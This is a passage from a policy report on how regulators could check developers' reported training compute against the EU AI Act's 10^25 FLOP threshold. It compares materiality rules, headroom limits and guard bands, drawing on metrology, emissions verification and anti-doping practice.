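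The work that developers need not count is larger still. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and other research. The shares of operations may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

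Because so much work is exempt, a small classification error can change the count substantially. If a company with OpenAI's ratio recorded 1% of its research compute as failed experiments when it had actually generated training data, the missing compute would cost about a tenth as much as its final training runs. The company's total chip-hours would still be correct, so to find the error a verifier would need records of what each job was for, preferably ones that engineers made before they knew how close the model would come to the threshold.

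## A claim just below the threshold

The developer that forgot to count its discarded synthetic data reported 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the correct total was 1.32 × 10^25. That error would be material under any sensible rule. If the error were only a few percent, materiality would be harder to judge, because the reported figure is so close to the EU threshold that a small correction may or may not take it across.

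The *headroom* is the distance between a reported figure and the legal threshold above it. A report of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP has a headroom of 4 × 10^23 operations below 10^25, or 4.2% of the report. Suppose it concerns a dense language model with 100 billion parameters and the developer counted 16 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The headroom is then worth about 0.67 trillion tokens.

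No AI law sets a materiality level for such a report, and no one appears to have published a proposal for one. The nearest thing is probably the 20% limit that researchers suggested for activities too small to track. The rules compared here are therefore this report's own, adapted from emissions verification, company accounts and metrology (the science of measurement).

### A fixed percentage

Suppose a verifier discovers that the developer left out 0.8 trillion tokens. The developer says they belonged to a failed experiment and so need not count. The verifier thinks they contributed to the final model, and the two still disagree when the verifier has to give its opinion.

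Training on those tokens took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is exactly 5% of the reported figure. If the verifier is right, the correct total is 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is above the threshold. But the error does not exceed a fixed 5% level, so the report passes.

A 2% level allows an error of only 1.92 × 10^23 operations, so the omission exceeds the limit. An error within 2% could raise this report's total to at most 9.79 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. But if the developer had reported 9.9 × 10^24, a 2% error could bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, which is above it.

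With a fixed 5% materiality level, a model can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold unnoticed whenever its reported compute is above 10^25 / 1.05, or 9.52 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 2% level, this can happen only above 9.80 × 10^24. The lower level also flags harmless errors, as it would for production data. For example, an omission of 0.5 trillion tokens is 3.1% of the reported compute, so it fails the 2% test even though the correct total of 9.9 × 10^24 is still below the threshold.

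### Limiting the error to the headroom

A headroom rule avoids this by making the allowed error shrink as the report approaches the threshold. For a report R, the largest understatement the verifier may let stand is the smaller of two amounts:

5% of R, or 10^25 − R

The table shows the result for several reports. The last column applies the sampling calculation for fuel deliveries to equal-sized training batches, again with a one-in-twenty risk of missing an omission as large as the allowed error.

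| Report (10^24 FLOP) | 5% of report | Headroom | Allowed error | Batches to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 (5%) | 62 |
| 9.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 (4.2%) | 74 |
| 9.8 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 (2.0%) | 149 |
| 9.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 (1.0%) | 299 |
| 9.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 (0.1%) | 2,995 |

For the report of 9.6 × 10^24, the rule adds almost no work. At 9.99 × 10^24, it requires fifty times as many checks as for a report far from the threshold, although this matters less if the logs are complete and a program can compare every batch. The choice of counting formula is a bigger obstacle, since it alone changed the total for the largest Llama 3.1 model by 9%.

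Understating its compute even more to escape the strict check would not help a developer much. A report of 9.0 × 10^24 leaves more headroom, but the verifier's tolerance rises only to 5%. For the model to be above the threshold, the report would have to be off by more than 11%, and errors that large are easier to find.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar idea, *compute accounting*, in which a data centre operator compares the total compute used for declared and verified work with the most its chips could have done. If too little is left over for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out. For the report of 9.6 × 10^24 operations, the unexplained compute would have to stay below 4 × 10^23 operations, or about 280,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

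### An error that changes the classification

Under a qualitative rule, an error is material if correcting it would move the model to the other side of the threshold. The EU's emissions verifiers apply such a test alongside their percentage limits, and SAB 99 includes a similar one for American accountants to consider.

When a reported total is understated and below the threshold, this rule combined with a 5% level gives the same verdict as the headroom rule, because an error that exceeds 5% or exceeds the gap to the threshold always exceeds the smaller of the two. The next table shows each rule applied to the 100-billion-parameter model.

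| Tokens left out (trillions) | Correct total (10^24 FLOP) | Fixed 5% | Fixed 2% | Headroom, or 5% plus classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.66 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.5 | 9.90 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 0.8 | 10.08 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1.0 | 10.20 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The headroom rule is useful in practice because it gives the verifier a number to plan around before the work starts. If the verifier only asks at the end whether the errors it found would change the classification, it may have planned its checks to catch errors of 5% and missed one of 4.5%.

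The qualitative rule covers more decisions, though, such as whether a company that modifies the model becomes a provider. If the original developer reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the one-third limit for modifications is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the missing 0.8 trillion tokens raises the limit to 3.36 × 10^24. A company that used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its modification would therefore take on duties because of the original developer's mistake. A similar error in a reported total of 5 × 10^24 could have the same effect, although it would be far too small to change the original model's classification.

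The qualitative rule would be too lenient without a percentage limit alongside it. A developer could report 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 8 × 10^24, and the error would not change the model's classification. The verifier also has to consider errors together. Three omissions of 1.5 × 10^23 operations each would not change the classification individually, but together they bring the total to 1.005 × 10^25.

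### A guard band for uncertainty

The rules so far deal with mistakes, so if the verifier finds none, the report of 9.6 × 10^24 passes under all of them, however rough the estimate. A *guard band* is a safety margin between the legal limit and the highest report the authority accepts as below it. Its width depends on the uncertainty of the estimate.

The calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that the errors follow a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is plausible because the developer multiplies its inputs, so an input that is 10% off puts the result 10% off. The second is that the estimate has no bias, so it is as likely to be too low as too high. The third is that the authority has no other information about the model's compute.

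The *standard uncertainty*, s, is here the standard deviation of the logarithm of the error. If s is 15%, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true count is within roughly 15% of the reported count. An s of 15% fits the European Commission's 30% margin if one reads that margin as a 95% confidence range.

The number of standard deviations between the report R and the limit T is

z = ln(T / R) / s

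For the report of 9.6 × 10^24, ln(10 / 9.6) is 0.041, and dividing by the uncertainty of 0.15 gives z ≈ 0.27. A normally distributed error exceeds 0.27 standard deviations about 39% of the time, which is the chance that the true count is above the threshold. With an uncertainty of 5%, z is 0.82 and the chance falls to 21%.

Suppose the authority wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a model that is really above the limit. The report must then lie at least 1.645 standard deviations below it, and the highest acceptable report is

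R = T × e^(−1.645 × s)

The limit is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP with s = 15% and 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP with s = 5%. The table shows how it changes if the authority accepts a different risk.

| Standard uncertainty | 10% risk (10^24 FLOP) | 5% risk (10^24 FLOP) | 1% risk (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.25 | 7.81 | 7.05 |
| 5% | 9.38 | 9.21 | 8.90 |
| 2% | 9.75 | 9.68 | 9.55 |

At a 5% risk, the authority would accept the report of 9.6 × 10^24 only if its standard uncertainty were about 2.5% or less. If the authority refused the report, the developer would have to notify the Commission or produce a better estimate, even though the model would still probably be below the threshold.

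The shape of the distribution matters less than the other two assumptions. With a normal distribution and 15% uncertainty, the limit is 8.0 × 10^24 if the 15% is a share of the reported figure, and 7.5 × 10^24 if it is a share of the threshold. But if developers' reports tend to be 5% too low, the chance that a model reported at 9.6 × 10^24 is above the threshold rises from 39% to 52%.

Other information can change the result even more. Suppose the authority has a separate estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 with an uncertainty of 10%. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 9.2 × 10^24 with an uncertainty of 8%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold drops to about 15%. This works only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and the Beam example showed that they often aren't.

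A guard band also can't replace checking for mistakes. If a developer reports 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP but omitted compute equal to 37.5% of that figure, as in the synthetic data example, the correct total is 1.07 × 10^25. The authority should first have the developer correct the count and then ask how uncertain it is. If it leaves mistakes of up to 5% uncorrected, it has to lower the highest figure it accepts by that much. With an uncertainty of 5%, the limit would be 8.8 × 10^24 instead of 9.2 × 10^24.

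### How metrology treats doubtful cases

Guard bands are standard practice in industry. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) describes several ways to decide whether something meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. A joint committee of measurement organisations wrote the guide, known as JCGM 106:2012, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) published this edition.

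The simplest rule is to compare the measured value with the limit and ignore the uncertainty. The guide calls this *simple acceptance* or *shared risk*. Very close to the limit, it gives the wrong answer up to half the time, so its users usually agree on how uncertain the measurement may be. When inspectors check measuring instruments, for example, they may require twice the standard uncertainty to be no more than a third of the largest error allowed. The European Commission's approach to training compute is similar. It bases the comparison on the central estimate and caps imprecision at 30%, which is a much looser limit than the inspectors' one.

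With *guarded acceptance*, the tester sets an acceptance limit stricter than the specification limit. This protects the customer from bad products but makes the producer throw away some good ones. In one of the guide's examples, 90 of every 100 resistors a factory makes meet the specification. With a narrow guard band between the two limits, the factory rejects 9 of the 10 bad resistors but also 7 of the good ones, so almost half of the resistors it rejects are good.

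*Guarded rejection* moves the limit the other way, so the tester rejects something only if it is clearly over the limit. The guide's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, the measured speed must be at least 107 km/h.

The guide notes that reducing one kind of wrong decision always increases the other if the measurement stays the same, and it treats the balance between them as a business or policy decision. An AI authority can therefore use the guide to work out how wide a guard band should be, but not which side of 10^25 to put it on.

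### How anti-doping laboratories treat doubtful cases

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has chosen a side. Athletes may have some substances in their urine up to a threshold. In WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian version of a technical document for laboratories, the agency adds a guard band above each threshold and calls the result the *decision limit*:

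decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × maximum standard uncertainty

For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1.00 microgram per millilitre and the maximum uncertainty is 10%. The formula gives 1.16, which WADA rounds up to 1.20. A laboratory reports an adverse finding only above 1.20, when it can be at least 95% confident that the athlete exceeded the threshold, so the athlete gets the benefit of the doubt. If the result is between 1.00 and 1.20, the laboratory reports it as negative but advises the authorities to consider it when they plan future tests.

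These values come from the version that took effect in 2021. ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories* reports that a later version has replaced it, and German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* gives that document the date 1 January 2026. The salbutamol limits are older than either version, and the same threshold and decision limit appear in WADA's 2018 statement on the cyclist Chris Froome, reproduced in Dopinglist's *WADA will not appeal UCI decision in Christopher Froome case*.

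In that case, WADA accepted that the result could have come from a permitted dose, so a measurement above the decision limit did not settle the matter. A provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can likewise argue that the model should not count as one with systemic risk, but that argument is about the model's capabilities rather than how its training compute reached that total.

WADA also withdraws the benefit of the doubt if another substance may be hiding the true amount. If a laboratory finds salbutamol together with a banned diuretic or another masking agent, it doesn't need to measure the salbutamol, because any amount is an adverse finding unless the athlete has a medical exemption for salbutamol. An AI authority could similarly deny any margin to a developer that deleted its training logs, at least if it had no good reason to delete them.

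WADA's formula, applied to the EU threshold with an uncertainty of 15%, would put the decision limit at 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.3 × 10^25 after rounding up. The report of 9.6 × 10^24 would pass easily, and one of 1.2 × 10^25 would also pass.

### Who should bear the doubt

The choice depends on how bad each kind of wrong decision is. Let B be the burden on a developer whose model the authority wrongly treats as above the threshold, and L the harm from a model it wrongly treats as below. If p is the chance that the model is really above, treating it as above is the better choice when

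p × L > (1 − p) × B

For the report of 9.6 × 10^24 with an uncertainty of 15%, p is 39%, so the authority should treat the model as above the threshold if L is more than about 1.5 times B. A guard band with a 5% risk implies that L is 19 times B. The police in the speeding example weigh the two errors the other way, since requiring 99.9% confidence implies that a wrong ticket is 999 times as bad as a missed speeder.

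B and L are very hard to measure for AI models, but a ratio of 19 seems high this close to the threshold. A model trained with 1.008 × 10^25 operations is about as dangerous as one trained with 9.9 × 10^24, which the legislators chose to leave below the threshold. Missing the larger model does about as much harm as setting the threshold 1% higher would have. The Commission can also designate that model later if it proves unusually capable.

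The burden on developers is more certain. If true counts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 23% of the models inside a 5% guard band are really above the threshold. For each model it rightly catches, the authority would also catch about three that have no obligations. Changing the uncertainty leaves this ratio the same but changes how many models fall inside the band. With an uncertainty of 5% instead of 15%, the band is a third as wide on that scale and catches a third as many models.

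The harm to a developer wrongly treated as above the threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, describes compute thresholds as an initial filter. Developers above the threshold assess their models' risks, and the results determine whether they have further duties. A wide guard band would be easy to justify if crossing the threshold led only to an assessment. Under the AI Act, however, the provider has to comply with all the duties for models with systemic risk while it contests the classification.

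A guard band also has much the same effect as a lower threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10^24 FLOP as the most cautious of three possible thresholds but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. Accepting only reports up to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP makes the same trade-off in a milder form. Legislators could have written that number into the law if they wanted it, so developers could fairly complain if an authority introduced it through a statistical formula.

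The strongest argument against giving the developer the benefit of the doubt is that the developer makes the measurement. An athlete doesn't run the drug-testing laboratory, and a driver doesn't operate the radar gun, so favouring them leaves the public less certain but gives them no way to make the measurement worse. An AI developer chooses its own assumptions and decides which logs to keep. If doubt always favoured the developer, it would have a reason to make its measurement less certain.

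This suggests using different standards for different decisions. A fine resembles a speeding ticket, so the Commission should have clear evidence that the developer exceeded the limit and was at fault. A request for better records burdens the developer far less, and a 39% chance of exceeding the threshold seems ample reason for one. OIML describes a similar arrangement in tests for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter in farm animals, where a sample that is suspect on the first test goes on to a confirmation procedure. Classification lies somewhere between a request for records and a fine, and comparing the central estimate with the threshold is a defensible compromise, provided someone has looked for omissions first.

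### The reward for measuring better

A guard band based on the developer's actual uncertainty gives the developer a reason to improve its records. Reducing the uncertainty from 15% to 5% raises its highest acceptable report from 7.8 to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so it can train with 18% more compute without having to notify the Commission. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, the difference is about a million GPU-hours. Reducing the uncertainty to 2% adds only another 5%.

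If the guard band is on the other side of the threshold, the incentive reverses, because worse records would let a developer train a larger model without being classified. A developer with an uncertainty of 5% would avoid classification up to 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, while one with an uncertainty of 15% would avoid it up to 1.28 × 10^25. WADA prevents this by using the same maximum uncertainty for every laboratory, so an athlete's decision limit doesn't depend on which laboratory tested the sample. A laboratory whose own uncertainty exceeds the maximum does not meet the requirements.

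Rewarding low uncertainty is a problem if the developer also estimates the uncertainty. A developer that reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP could claim an uncertainty of 2% and pass. The authority could instead assign standard values, such as 15% for an estimate with an assumed utilisation and 5% for a count based on complete logs. These values are illustrative. The emissions rules do much the same with their tiers for fuel meters. WADA bases its maximum values mostly on how closely different laboratories agree when they analyse the same samples. For compute, several auditors could independently count the operations in one well-documented training run, and the spread of their results would give a first estimate of the uncertainty.

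Better hardware could eventually make most of this unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor for each AI chip that tracks how much computation went into every intermediate result. The processor would attach this number to the result as a verifiable receipt and pass the receipt on to the next processor. Anyone with the receipts could trace the final model back to its random starting values and add up the operations. Failed experiments would presumably not be counted, since none of their results would lead to the final model.

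Such a count would still need rules about what to include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a developer that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25, because they recalculate activations, which the Commission doesn't require providers to count. With the same amount of repetition, the chips behind a report of 9.6 × 10^24 would show 1.44 × 10^25 on their counters. That is 50% more than reported, so the developer would appear to have underreported even though it had followed the rules. Recalculating the whole model once adds only about a third, but even that would exceed the headroom many times over, so the processors would have to record repeated calculations separately.

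### Developers who aim just below the threshold

A report of 9.6 × 10^24 may be a coincidence, but a developer that knows about the threshold might also choose to stop training just below it. Firms often stay just below legal thresholds. In France, many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, and an unusually large number of firms report 49.

A cluster like this can form because some firms really do stop growing and others may grow and misreport. For AI models, staying below the threshold is legal and arguably welcome, since the developer uses less compute, while misreporting is the kind of error that a materiality rule exists to catch. A cluster alone doesn't show which has happened, but it would justify closer checks of the models in it.

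There appears to be no published evidence that AI models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and there have been too few models to show it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives estimates from April 2025 that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 2 exceeded 10^26, which leaves about 28 in that tenfold range. If models were equally common just below 10^25 on a logarithmic scale, we would expect about three between 7.8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and only about 0.5 between 9.6 × 10^24 and 10^25. Finding two models in the narrower range would prove very little. The wider range would have to contain at least seven before the probability of finding that many by chance fell below 5%.

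Those models also provide little evidence of how developers respond to the Act, because its duties for such models began to apply only in August 2025. Later data should be more useful. The same paper's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, which leaves about 84 in between. One would then expect nine models between 7.8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and 18 would be hard to explain by chance.

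Outside estimates would blur such a cluster, however. The two methods of estimating compute typically differ by a factor of 1.4, so a group of models at 9.6 × 10^24 would appear scattered on both sides of the threshold. Providers' own figures would show the cluster much more clearly, but a provider with an estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 normally keeps it private until the Commission asks for it.
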